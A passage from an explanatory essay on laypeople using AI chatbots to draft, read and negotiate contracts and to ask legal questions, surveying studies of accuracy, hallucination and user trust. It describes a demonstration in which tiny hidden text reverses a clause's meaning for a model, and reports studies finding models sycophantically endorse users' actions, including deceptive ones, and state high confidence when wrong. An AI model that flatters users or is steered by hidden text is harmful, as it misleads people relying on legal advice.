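Some of the results are still useful to laypeople. In the tasks with high legal risks, tools made for lawyers included an explicit warning in 83% of drafts, and general chatbots in 55%. The human lawyers gave no warnings, even about a penalty clause that might have been unenforceable in New York, though they may have assumed that their reader would know. The lawyers did better when the facts were scattered. In a task that combined a template, a term sheet and emails, only a human copied a company's details correctly from a screenshot, and every AI draft had them wrong or incomplete. But one lawyer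 wrote 9% instead of 10% in a penalty clause, a mistake none of the tools made. The specialised tools were no more reliable overall than the general chatbots (57.6% against 58.3%), so laypeople seem to lose little by using an ordinary chatbot.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. Newer tests have mostly measured narrower skills than Guo's did. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) tested four small, cheap models on 22 types of clause and scored the results on nine criteria, including how the clause divides risk and whether it suits the situation. Clauses that read smoothly could still fail. A privacy clause, for instance, may not distinguish the company that decides how to use personal data from one that only processes the data for it.

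*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a small model for Japanese law, reports the widest gap between drafting and reviewing. When the model wrote whole contracts from a term sheet (a list of the agreed points), it scored 0.829 out of 1 for including those points. When it reviewed clauses, it found only 0.240 of the issues on a checklist that came from a drafting committee under lawyers' supervision. There were only six test drafts, and the two scores measure different things. But the gap resembles what happened to Alice and Bob, whose chatbot wrote down what they had agreed and did not point out what they had forgotten. Sajja and Zimmermann's negotiating models also wrote no clauses for things going wrong until the researchers told them to. Judging by the warnings in Guo's study, larger models are better at noticing risks, but almost half of the general chatbots' drafts in the riskiest tasks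 had no such warnings.

A model might at least catch errors such as a wrong surname in a finished contract. Lawyers call this final check "scrubbing", and it seems well suited to software because it is routine and requires close attention to long documents. *ContractScrub*, a set of test problems from 2026, was the first formal test of models on this task.

### Enforceable but unsuitable

Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, objects to generating contracts at all. Mik accepts that a model can produce an enforceable contract, which binds the people who sign it whether or not they have read it. But enforceability is a low standard, and a contract that is "viable" in Mik's sense must also suit the transaction and comply with the law that governs it. Delivery terms for a hundred tonnes of coconuts, for example, would not suit the purchase of an underwater cable.

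Mik expects models to reproduce what is common even when it doesn't fit, because they learn from contracts written in many countries over many decades. For example, the UK's highest court changed the test for penalty clauses in 2015, but far more of the contracts available for training follow the previous test, from 1914. Contracts are also harder to check than computer code because nobody can run one to see whether it works, so the faults come out when the parties are already in a dispute.

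A clear contract with bad terms may be worse than a nonsensical one. If the wording makes no sense, there is no written contract, and the parties can prove what they agreed in other ways. English courts, whose decisions Mik mostly relies on, can also strike out an unlawful clause, correct an obvious error or add a term that the deal needs. They are much less willing to do this many times in one document, because they would then be writing the contract themselves. They will usually enforce clear wording even if it makes for a bad deal. Alice's payment clause, for example, is clear but could leave her without the car, the title or the money.

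Contrary to Mik's claim, models do use the details of a transaction. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote some of the contracts in their experiment to point the other way, keeping the type of deal and the law the same, the models' predictions of the hidden term changed with the text. Arbel and Hoffman estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific wording. But the models did much worse on unusual terms, so Mik is right that they lean towards what is common.

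More than 40% of the first drafts by the experienced lawyers in Guo's study were unreliable too, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may have nothing in writing without a model's draft. Mik concedes that people already sign documents from the internet without reading them, and that nobody may ever look at the contract again if both sides keep their promises.

Mik's argument for templates is harder to answer. Lawyers usually adapt a document that other lawyers have already checked and used, so they only have to review the changes. With a generated contract, someone has to check every line, so the model saves time only on writing. Alice and Bob could combine the two methods by filling in the official form, asking the chatbot for only the one or two extra clauses they need, and signing those on an attached page. They would then have only a few generated lines to check.

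### Reading a contract someone else wrote

The other side writes most of the contracts that ordinary people sign, and hardly anyone reads them. In a study that Williams cites, only one or two of every thousand online shoppers read the licence agreement. An imperfect chatbot can therefore still be an improvement, as long as it doesn't lead people to sign contracts they would otherwise have refused by telling them the contract is fine.

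A tenant can paste a lease into a chatbot and ask what it would cost to leave early, who pays for repairs and which clauses are unusual. The answers are easier to check if the tenant names the state and asks for the clause number and exact wording behind each answer. Models are often good at explaining a single clause. When Alice and Bob asked about the "as is" clause, ChatGPT explained it correctly and added that a seller who knowingly hides a defect may still be liable.

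In one test of reading accuracy, Noam Kolt asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 200 questions about websites' terms of service, and it answered 77% correctly, according to Williams. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 newer models on finding risky clauses in commercial contracts. Open models, which anyone can download, made more mistakes than proprietary ones and had particular trouble with long or uncommon clauses. Trouble with uncommon clauses is a serious weakness for a tenant, who most needs to hear about them.

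Some of the newest comparisons come from companies that are selling a product. LegalOn, which makes contract review software, compared its product's contract reviews with general-purpose models' reviews of the same contracts. Another language model judged each pair in both orders, without being told who had written which review. These were sensible precautions, but LegalOn excluded ties when it calculated how often the judge preferred its product, which makes any lead look larger.

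Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest a way to look for unusual terms. Because models are good at predicting normal terms, the tenant could ask what a typical lease says about early departure or repairs before showing the model the landlord's version, and then compare the two. An official model lease, if there is one, could be used the same way and might be more reliable. Neither comparison shows whether a clause is lawful. Mik gives the example of clauses that send consumers' disputes to private arbitration, which are common in the United States but may be unacceptable in the European Union.

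The other side may also write a contract to mislead a language model. Williams describes a demonstration by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher, who inserted "don't" in one-point type between "sellers" and "waive" in a clause about liability. A person would see that the sellers waive something, while a model would read the opposite. Williams thinks such tricks are very unlikely between two private people but a real concern when a business writes the contract. A tenant can guard against this one by copying the lease into a plain text file, where all the words are the same size, and comparing the important clauses with the original.

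Once the tenant has found a bad clause, the model can write a replacement, as it did with Alice's warranty. Whether the landlord will accept it depends on information the model lacks, such as how many other people want the flat. A customer usually can't negotiate a phone company's standard terms, so reading them mainly helps the customer decide whether to sign.

### Negotiating with a model's help

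A model's advice may depend on the type of client. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell gave GPT-4 Turbo thirty standard clauses from a commercial lease, one at a time, and asked whether the client should renegotiate each one. For each clause, Snell changed only the client, who was an individual, a small private company, a large public company or a nonprofit organisation. The model had to answer with a number from 0 (the clause is acceptable) to 100 (the client should renegotiate it).

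A model may give a different number each time, so Snell used the probabilities it assigned to its five likeliest answers and calculated their weighted average. For an individual asking about the clause that describes the premises, the likeliest answer by far was 25, and the calculation was

(25 × 0.7863 + 50 × 0.1118 + 75 × 0.0697 + 20 × 0.0063 + 85 × 0.0058) ÷ 0.9799 ≈ 31.7

The division is needed because these five answers account for only 98% of the probability. Snell then subtracted the individual's score for each clause from the other clients' scores. On average, the small company's score was 3.98 points higher than the individual's, the nonprofit's 3.71 and the large company's 2.99. The scores were close for most clauses, but on one the small company's was 39 points higher than the individual's. The individual's lead never exceeded about 8 points on any clause.

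The average differences are small, and Snell did not test whether they could be due to chance. The experiment covered only one type of lease and one model, which is now old. A number is also a crude substitute for the advice a real client would get. Even if the pattern is real, it may not be prejudice, because individuals often have less bargaining power and it may be realistic for them to ask for less. But a tenant who followed the advice would still ask for less, and probably get less. Asking the chatbot what a large company's lawyer would want to change is one precaution, though the experiment didn't test it.

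Language models have begun to negotiate contracts, which usually takes several rounds of edits. RedlineBench, a 2026 test by the AI company micro1 and a partner called Crosby, has models edit business software contracts over several rounds. Lawyers edited the same contracts and identified the most important decisions at each stage, and the models' scores depend on those decisions. GPT-5.5 scored highest. Contracts like these have lawyers on both sides, so the result is weak evidence of how well a free chatbot would help a tenant.

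In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models played both the buyer and the seller of a house. In one version the buyer was in a weak position, with a growing family in an apartment, no other houses in view, a target of $225,000 and a limit of $235,000. Some models, including GPT-4o mini, consistently ended up at $225,000 whether the buyer's position was weak or strong. They seem to have fixed on the number in their instructions and ignored how badly each side needed the deal. GPT-4.1 nano, playing the seller, often captured all the gain that the two sides could have shared. Someone who gives a model a target price should therefore choose it carefully, because the model may not try to do better.

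The most realistic evidence that a stronger model gets a better bargain comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In December 2025 it ran a week-long market in second-hand goods for 69 of its employees. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each employee had a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and at what price, then did all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, which the employees then exchanged.

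Without telling the participants, the company also ran the market with different models. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone in two of the four versions. In the other two, people were randomly assigned Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, so negotiating skill didn't determine who got the better model. For 161 items that sold in at least two versions, Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers, according to Enterprise DNA. That is roughly an eighth of the average deal, which was worth about $21.50. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reported that Opus agents also closed about two more deals on average. The people with the weaker model didn't notice that they had done worse, probably because they had nothing to compare their deals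 with.

Colleagues selling each other ping-pong balls have little reason to bargain hard, so the gap could be larger or smaller between strangers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) noted that few studies had examined how agents working for consumers negotiate with agents working for businesses. If a property company pays for the strongest model and a tenant uses a free one, the tenant could do worse than if both had negotiated in person, but this is a guess based on an experiment with much smaller deals.

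Alice and Bob avoided the problem by using one conversation that both could see. When ChatGPT suggested the warranty, it told them that the clause would protect Bob better and put more risk on Alice, so she could decide with the same information he had. For small deals between people who trust each other, this is probably better than having a separate chatbot argue for each side.

### Contracts without lawyers in practice

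People wrote contracts without lawyers long before chatbots. Nenadic traces the practice from the templates that trade and consumer associations gave their members to the contract generators now run by companies such as Rocket Lawyer in the United States and LawDepot in Britain. Generators are especially common for privacy policies. Nenadic's own research found them in use on Swiss websites, and Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that they account for 20% of the privacy policies of apps on the Google Play Store.

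Platforms go further and supply the contract themselves. Apple's default licence applies to every app in its App Store unless the developer opts out, and close to a million apps use it. Developers who prefer their own licence must still include certain terms set by Apple. A small developer therefore gets a working contract without a lawyer or a chatbot, but it is the same contract everyone else gets. Nenadic expects AI to combine the low price and large scale of these defaults with terms that suit the individual deal.

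Individuals and small businesses increasingly use chatbots to write contracts, but the best-documented examples are still news stories, like the Florida home sale. The seller in that case paid for a lawyer's review, which costs very little next to the price of a house. But two hours of review at Clio's average rate for contract work would cost Alice 15% of the price of her car.

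## Asking a legal question and how accurate the answers are

Alice and Bob could check their contract against what they had agreed, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lawsuit usually doesn't know the law well enough to check the answer. The person asking controls only the question, and the quality of the answer also depends on the model.

### A debt question put badly and well

Suppose someone in Brooklyn stopped paying a credit card bill in mid-2022. In November 2026 a stranger hands them a summons from a company that bought the debt and wants $2,400. They ask a chatbot:

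> I'm being sued over an old credit card debt. It's too old for them to sue me, right?

"Yes, probably" would be correct. Since April 2022, New York has given creditors three years to sue over consumer credit, and here the three years ended in mid-2025. But the court won't apply the time limit unless the borrower raises it, normally in a written answer to the lawsuit. A borrower who reads "yes" and ignores the summons will probably lose by default and owe the $2,400 anyway. The borrower most needs to know the deadline for filing that written answer, which they didn't ask about.

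A better version would be:

> I live in Brooklyn, New York. On November 10, 2026 someone handed me a summons and complaint from the Civil Court. A company I have never dealt with wants $2,400 for a credit card debt it bought. My last regular payment was in May 2022. In January 2026 a collector phoned me and I sent $50. I have not signed a settlement, and I know of no judgment against me. Both documents are below, without my name or account number. What do I have to do, and by what date? What defences might I have, and which facts do they depend on? For each rule, give the section number and a link to the official text, and tell me whether it has changed since 2020. If you need to know anything else, ask me before you answer.

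If the question doesn't name the state, the model's answer may follow the wrong state's law. Creditors in Michigan generally have six years to bring the same claim, so a borrower who relied on an answer based on Michigan law would conclude that the lawsuit was filed in time.

Without the dates, the model can't calculate whether the three years have passed or when the answer is due. A borrower who receives the papers in person in New York City has 20 days to answer, so this answer is due November 30. For most other methods of delivery, the period is 30 days and starts later. If the model used the 30-day period, the borrower would file late.

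A borrower might leave out the $50 payment because it seems trivial. In many states, a small payment can restart the time limit for suing over a debt. New York no longer allows this once the limit has expired, and it had expired about seven months before this payment. Few borrowers know which payments matter, so it is better to mention them all.

An earlier court judgment or settlement can change the whole answer. After a default judgment, a list of defences is of little use until the borrower has asked the court to set the judgment aside. A borrower who has signed a settlement may owe money under it, however old the card debt is.

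The documents help prevent the borrower's own mistakes, such as confusing the bank with the company that bought the debt. A New York complaint over a card debt should also state the date of the last payment, which the borrower can compare with old bank statements.

Asking for section numbers and links doesn't make the answer correct, but it gives the borrower sources to check. The question about changes since 2020 is included because New York's limit used to be six years.

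The last sentence, like the one at the end of Alice's request, is meant to stop the model from silently filling in missing facts. It may not always work, so it is safer to supply the facts than to rely on the model to ask for them. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

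The position of the facts may matter too. In a 2024 experiment that Lou and Shin cite, models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long text and did much worse when it was in the middle. A borrower who pastes in a long document may get a better answer by putting the facts and the question before or after it.

Even names can change an answer. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech divorce to four small models and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. When one parent had repeatedly hurt the other, GPT-5 nano gave the violent parent an average of 2% of the parenting time if named Adam and 22% if named Eve. The result is preliminary because the answers varied a lot from run to run and the two parents' circumstances differed slightly. Replacing names with "Parent 1" and "Parent 2" is easy and also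 protects the family's privacy.

### Kinds of error

In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, sorts the errors of legal AI into two kinds. Errors of commission appear in the text, such as an invented case or a false account of a real one, so a reader can look them up. Errors of omission are things the answer leaves out, so checking the text doesn't reveal them. For example, a borrower could confirm that every sentence in an answer is true and still lose because the answer never mentioned the deadline.

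Invented cases are the best-known errors, partly because people have copied them into court papers. Models seem to invent or misquote cases much more often than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent mentioned in essays written by several models, and found that 66.9% of the mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Some of those models, such as OpenAI's o3, are now old. The borrower's question depends mainly on statutes and court rules, where models appear to be more reliable.

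A false account of a real case is harder to detect than an invented case, because a quick search will show that the case exists. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduced a set of test problems for this error, made from decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025.

Law from the wrong place can also look convincing. A New York judge cited by Williams calls this "jurisdictional slippage" and gives the example of filings that ignore the appeals court decisions binding the judge who will read them. Models have more trouble when a question involves law from several places or courts. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile different legal authorities. Across all models, 20.7% of answers to those questions were fully correct, compared with 28.4% for the whole test.

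Another risk is that models rely on repealed law, for the reason Mik gave about penalty clauses. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this with Indian contract law. Until 2018, Indian courts could choose whether to order someone who had broken a contract to carry it out. An amendment that year made such orders the normal remedy, with some exceptions. Of 50 questions about older rules, ChatGPT answered 46 correctly, the search-based chatbot Perplexity 40 and Meta AI 36. Of ten questions mostly about the amendment, they answered seven, six and five correctly.

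John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweigh the newer statute, but they could not look inside the models to test this. Ten questions are too few to measure the drop precisely. On Vals AI's test, where models can search and take up to three hours, questions about whether a rule was still good law were barely harder than the rest (27.3% fully correct).

Perplexity got a time limit wrong in its answer to one of the Indian questions. A buyer hired someone else to complete a deal after the seller broke the contract, then sued the seller for the cost. The law requires the buyer to give at least thirty days' written notice first, but Perplexity invented a "7-day cure period" instead. A person who relied on that answer would have acted more than three weeks too early.

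The person asking is best placed to prevent errors that come from wrong assumptions about the facts. These errors are easy to miss because the answer may state the law correctly. For example, a model could describe Michigan's six-year limit accurately but apply it to the borrower in Brooklyn.

### What looking up sources changes

Many chatbots and nearly all professional legal tools use a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the software searches for the passages that best match the question, by wording or by meaning, and adds them to the model's input.

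Search should help most with invented and outdated law. In the Japanese bar exam study, models that received the text of the relevant laws made fewer false references than the same models without it. Search also gives the reader a link to follow. But the borrower's first question doesn't name a state, so the search may return a page about another state's time limit, and the model will then repeat that limit. Search also can't supply the date the borrower received the papers.

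*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each combining one of four models with one of two search methods, on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system overall, GPT-5 with a search that matched words, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code. The worst systems used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, and did so in nearly half of their answers.

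Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim. The search method also mattered. GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 36% of its answers on data protection when the search matched meaning instead of words. The experiment doesn't show how much searching helped, since no model answered without it.

The systems did particularly badly on questions that contained a mistake. For instance, Das and colleagues asked how the data protection law requires companies to file their assessments in a public register, which it doesn't. Many systems explained the requirement as if it existed. On a second set of questions, written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with word matching made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to data protection questions with a false premise, compared with 16% for general questions. Only 26 questions had a false premise, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the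 result is a good reason to ask "is this debt too old?" instead of "it's too old, right?"

Giving a model more sources doesn't always improve its answers. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) found that NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, did no better with a contracts textbook than Google's Gemini model did without it. On questions that the textbook answered, law professors preferred NotebookLM's answer to Gemini's 42% of the time. The model may already have known the material, or the long book may have distracted it. Search should help more with the borrower's problem, which depends on a recent state rule that a model might not know.

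### Measurements from 2024 to autumn 2026

The early figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucinations in 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of the answers, according to Lou and Shin. The same year, Stanford researchers put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time and Westlaw's tool more than 34%, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. These tools searched legal databases before answering, which probably explains much of the improvement, but the two studies asked different questions.

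By October 2025, AI had outscored lawyers on one test of legal research. Vals AI compared three legal tools and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 US research questions from large law firms. The lawyers averaged 69%, ChatGPT 74% and the legal tools between 76% and 78%, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. The scores combined accuracy, clarity and source quality. The legal tools cited better sources on average, but ChatGPT, which searched the web, did better on questions about the most recent law. As in Guo's drafting test, laypeople seem to lose little by using an ordinary chatbot instead of a legal tool.

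In June 2026, Salinas and colleagues published the comparison with human experts that attracted the most attention. They recruited sixteen professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty of them. Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered all forty. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing their source. They chose the answer they would rather give a student and could flag either as harmful.

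In 2,918 comparisons, professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. The share flagged as harmful ranged from 1% to nearly 40% for individual professors. The professors tended to prefer longer answers, but length and style explained only part of the AI's lead.

This is strong evidence that models can explain general contract law well, but weaker evidence about their legal advice. "Harmful" meant likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, and no client stood to lose money or miss a deadline. The professors had about three minutes per answer and did no research, conditions a careful lawyer would avoid. On the other hand, the professors judged the answers in August 2025, and models have improved since. When the researchers used another language model as the judge,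 newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 ranked higher still. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, said in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the team was not advocating "wholesale adoption of AI tutors", though the results did not support blanket scepticism either.

The Indian tests from early 2026 used the free or ordinary versions of chatbots that people actually have. John and colleagues turned sixty contract cases into short stories without names or dates and asked each chatbot for a verdict, the relevant statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) got 88.3% of the verdicts right, Perplexity 76.7% and Meta AI, used through WhatsApp, 68.3%. Errors made with a confidence score of 9 or 10 were 6.7% of all ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's.

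Meta AI got nineteen cases wrong and reported being confident in all nineteen answers. Its average confidence score was 9.1, close to ChatGPT's 9.4, although Meta AI was much less accurate. The instructions told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have discouraged them from expressing doubt. A chatbot's stated confidence therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether its legal answer is right, at least when the question demands a verdict.

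Vals AI's test of August 2026 is closer to what lawyers do. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points that a correct answer must contain, a little over nine on average. Models could search case law and the web. Claude Opus 5, the best model, earned 90.58% of the available points but covered every required point in only 55.29% of its answers. A model that gets each point right 94% of the time will get nine out of nine right only about 57% of the time, if its mistakes are independent:

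0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57

The stricter score matters more to the borrower, because a missing point could be the deadline. But many answers that missed something were still mostly right. A lawyer's answer might miss points too, though the page gives no score for lawyers on these questions.

Results varied widely by subject. Family law was the hardest, and even Opus 5 got only 9 of 22 questions (40.9%) fully right. That is discouraging for people without lawyers, since divorce and custody are common reasons to need one. Opus 5 also took about half an hour and cost $6.76 per question, so a chatbot that replies in a few seconds has done much less research.

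Models score higher on narrower tasks. LegalBench is a public collection of short exercises, such as deciding whether a fact matters to a legal issue or what a clause means. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking in October 2026, with 88.56%. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, scored 80.46%, and GPT-3.5 scored 64.37%. The best models now differ by only a point or two, so the choice between them hardly matters for exercises like these.

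The choice of model may matter more when a model doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them difficult factual questions in several fields, including law. When a model fails to answer correctly, it may give a wrong answer, give a partial one, or admit that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these failures that are wrong answers. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In November the firm put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

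A model can be more accurate and still give more wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 79 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives about ten wrong answers. A model that answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest gives one or two, and leaves about 38 unanswered. The borrower might prefer the second model, since "I don't know the deadline in your court" would send them to the court clerk. But this test covers general knowledge, and these figures don't include a separate rate for legal questions.

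Williams explains why these results can't be compared or combined into one error rate for legal answers. The studies define errors differently and test particular tools at one point in time. They also don't grade how serious an error is or how likely a reader is to catch it. A slightly wrong case name and a wrong deadline might each count as one error, though only the wrong deadline is likely to lose the case.

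### Questions that lawyers have already tidied

Lou and Shin have a more basic objection to using such scores as evidence that AI will help people without lawyers. In the usual benchmarks, a legal expert has already selected the facts, put them in order and identified the issue. They call this preparation lawyering and distinguish it from legal reasoning, which the benchmarks measure. The scores therefore measure roughly how well a model can do when an expert has prepared the question. People without lawyers are more likely to write something like the borrower's first message.

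There is good evidence that laypeople describe their cases less well than lawyers do. In a 2011 survey of federal judges and court clerks, which Lou and Shin cite, respondents complained of filings that left out important facts or buried them in a long story. A 2022 experiment gave laypeople and trained lawyers the same facts and had each write a claim on a mock court website. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's lower on average, though there were good claims from laypeople and bad ones from lawyers.

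To see whether this would affect legal scores, Lou and Shin took 100 four-option multiple-choice questions in English from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exams. They tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on the questions as originally worded, then on damaged versions.

One version had a typing error in every fourth, third or second word, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal". Another had 10 or 30 irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery both before and after each question. A third put two such sentences between every sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

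Accuracy generally fell as the damage increased, though not always steadily. The ranking of the three models changed in all three versions, which suggests the best model for a lawyer may not be the best for a layperson. GPT-4.1-nano began some answers with "Likely a typo...", although the instructions asked only for the letter of the answer. Lou and Shin expect real messages to cause more trouble than the scenery did, because irrelevant details about the case are harder to ignore than a description of a sunset.

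The experiment is small, as the paper acknowledges. With 100 questions, luck can move a score by several points, so changes in rank between models with similar scores may mean little. All three models were small and are now old. Few people make a mistake in every second word, and larger models are probably better at understanding text with that many mistakes. The experiment also didn't remove any facts, although a missing fact is likely to harm an answer more than a spelling mistake. A reader can still understand "lease select ll statements", but can't work out the date on which the borrower received the summons if the message doesn't give it.

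Lou and Shin also warn that progress could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. The training that makes models reason better seems to make them less willing to decline to answer, so their scores on complete questions could rise while their answers to incomplete ones get worse. Gemini 4's low guessing rates are slight evidence against this, since they show that a recent model can often decline. But declining a trivia question is different from noticing that a question about a lawsuit leaves out the date.

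Das and colleagues tested systems on citizens' and experts' questions about the civil code. The system that used Llama 3.1 8B and searched by word matching made unsupported claims in 80% of its answers to citizens' questions and 26% of its answers to experts' questions. With GPT-5 and the same search, the rates were about 3% for citizens and 12% for experts, so a better model removed the citizens' disadvantage. But the citizens' questions were clear and one sentence long, such as at what age a child's consent is valid, and a real citizen's message would need tidying first.

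Lou and Shin knew of no study that had measured the gap across several areas of law. They want benchmarks that show how large the gap is, what causes it and which models have the smallest one. A test could give laypeople the papers from real debt, eviction and custody cases and have them write to a chatbot in their own words, while lawyers write up the same cases for the chatbot. Lawyers who didn't know whether a layperson or a lawyer had written each prompt would then grade the answers, including whether each one gave the right deadline.

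Such a test should also let the chatbot ask questions. In the LEXam experiment, a model had one chance to answer and got no credit for withholding an answer. The borrower in Brooklyn could reply if the chatbot asked when the summons arrived. If models reliably asked for missing facts like this, a badly put question would matter much less.

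## Deciding how far to rely on the answer

Even if a chatbot asked for every missing fact, the borrower in Brooklyn would still have to decide whether to act on its answer. Most people in this position seem to also consult another source, though usually not a lawyer.

### Who asks, and what for

The best evidence on who uses chatbots for legal problems comes from a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026 by JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 people had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Only 6% of the chatbot users, about fourteen people, relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot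 users used an average of 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, while everyone else used 1.9.

Chatbot users were less likely than other people surveyed to have seen a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), but somewhat more likely to have contacted a legal helpline or Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities. This doesn't show that chatbots replace solicitors, because the users were also younger and more often male and in work, and their disputes may have been of a kind for which few people hire a solicitor. The survey recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so it missed people who are rarely online. The share of the whole population that uses chatbots this way is probably lower than in the survey.

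Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their conversations. They most often asked about their rights in everyday disputes, such as those over faulty goods, deposits and dismissals. Many wanted help writing a complaint. One person, whom a bailiff had contacted about council tax on a former home, asked for a script for the phone call. Another pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Some used the chatbot to check their lawyer's work, including a home buyer whose solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height. Others were frightened and wanted reassurance.

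Two-thirds of the users shared no conversations, and the rest chose which ones to send, so embarrassing or unsuccessful ones are probably underrepresented. JUSTICE has not yet assessed the chatbots' replies or found out what people did with them.

Other research suggests that many people do act on the answers. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, surveyed more than 900 people. About 21% had used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them found the advice credible and acted on it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 first-hand reports on Reddit of using AI-generated advice for real legal problems. Most of the writers didn't mention checking the advice. A minority compared several models' answers or asked other Reddit users to look for mistakes before acting.

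The Reddit accounts probably understate how much people check answers, because some may check without thinking it worth mentioning in a post. The British users' 3.7 sources also suggest that people check more than those accounts show, although asking a relative is a weak check on a point of law.

### Why a model's advice is convincing

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from ChatGPT with advice from lawyers in three experiments with a total of 288 people in the UK. For each of 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, the researchers got one short answer from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer who specialised in the subject. In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Half of them knew who had written each answer.

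When the source was hidden, the model's advice averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new people repeated this result with a smaller gap (7.08 against 6.82). When people knew the source, the two were about equal, at 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers. Knowing that a model had written the advice didn't put people off, but they seemed to trust the lawyers' advice more once they knew lawyers had written it.

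In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer. They scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer about 59% of the time.

The researchers didn't check whether the advice was right, so the ratings don't show that people preferred bad advice, but one published example shows how that could happen. A homeowner said the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The model advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

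It isn't clear why people preferred the model's answers. They were shorter (124 words on average against 170) but harder to read by a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also tend to set out both sides of a question, while models often sound certain. Owens and colleagues similarly attribute the influence of AI advice on Reddit users to its lawyer-like form and reassuring tone. Fluent legal prose was reasonable evidence that someone with training had written it, but it no longer is now that chatbots can write it too. John and colleagues' test showed that a model's stated confidence is no substitute for that evidence.

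### When the chatbot takes your side

Sycophancy makes advice more persuasive because people like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested eleven models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People also put more trust in the more sycophantic models. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so this preference can make models more sycophantic.

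Sycophancy in legal advice is harder to spot than flattery. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 461 disputes from Chinese and American court decisions. Legal experts wrote up each dispute twice, once as the client saw it and once as the court did. One model played the client. The model under test interviewed it for up to ten turns, then wrote a memo on the case. A panel of other models scored the memo, and on a sample, the panel's decisions matched those of legal experts 95.5% of the time.

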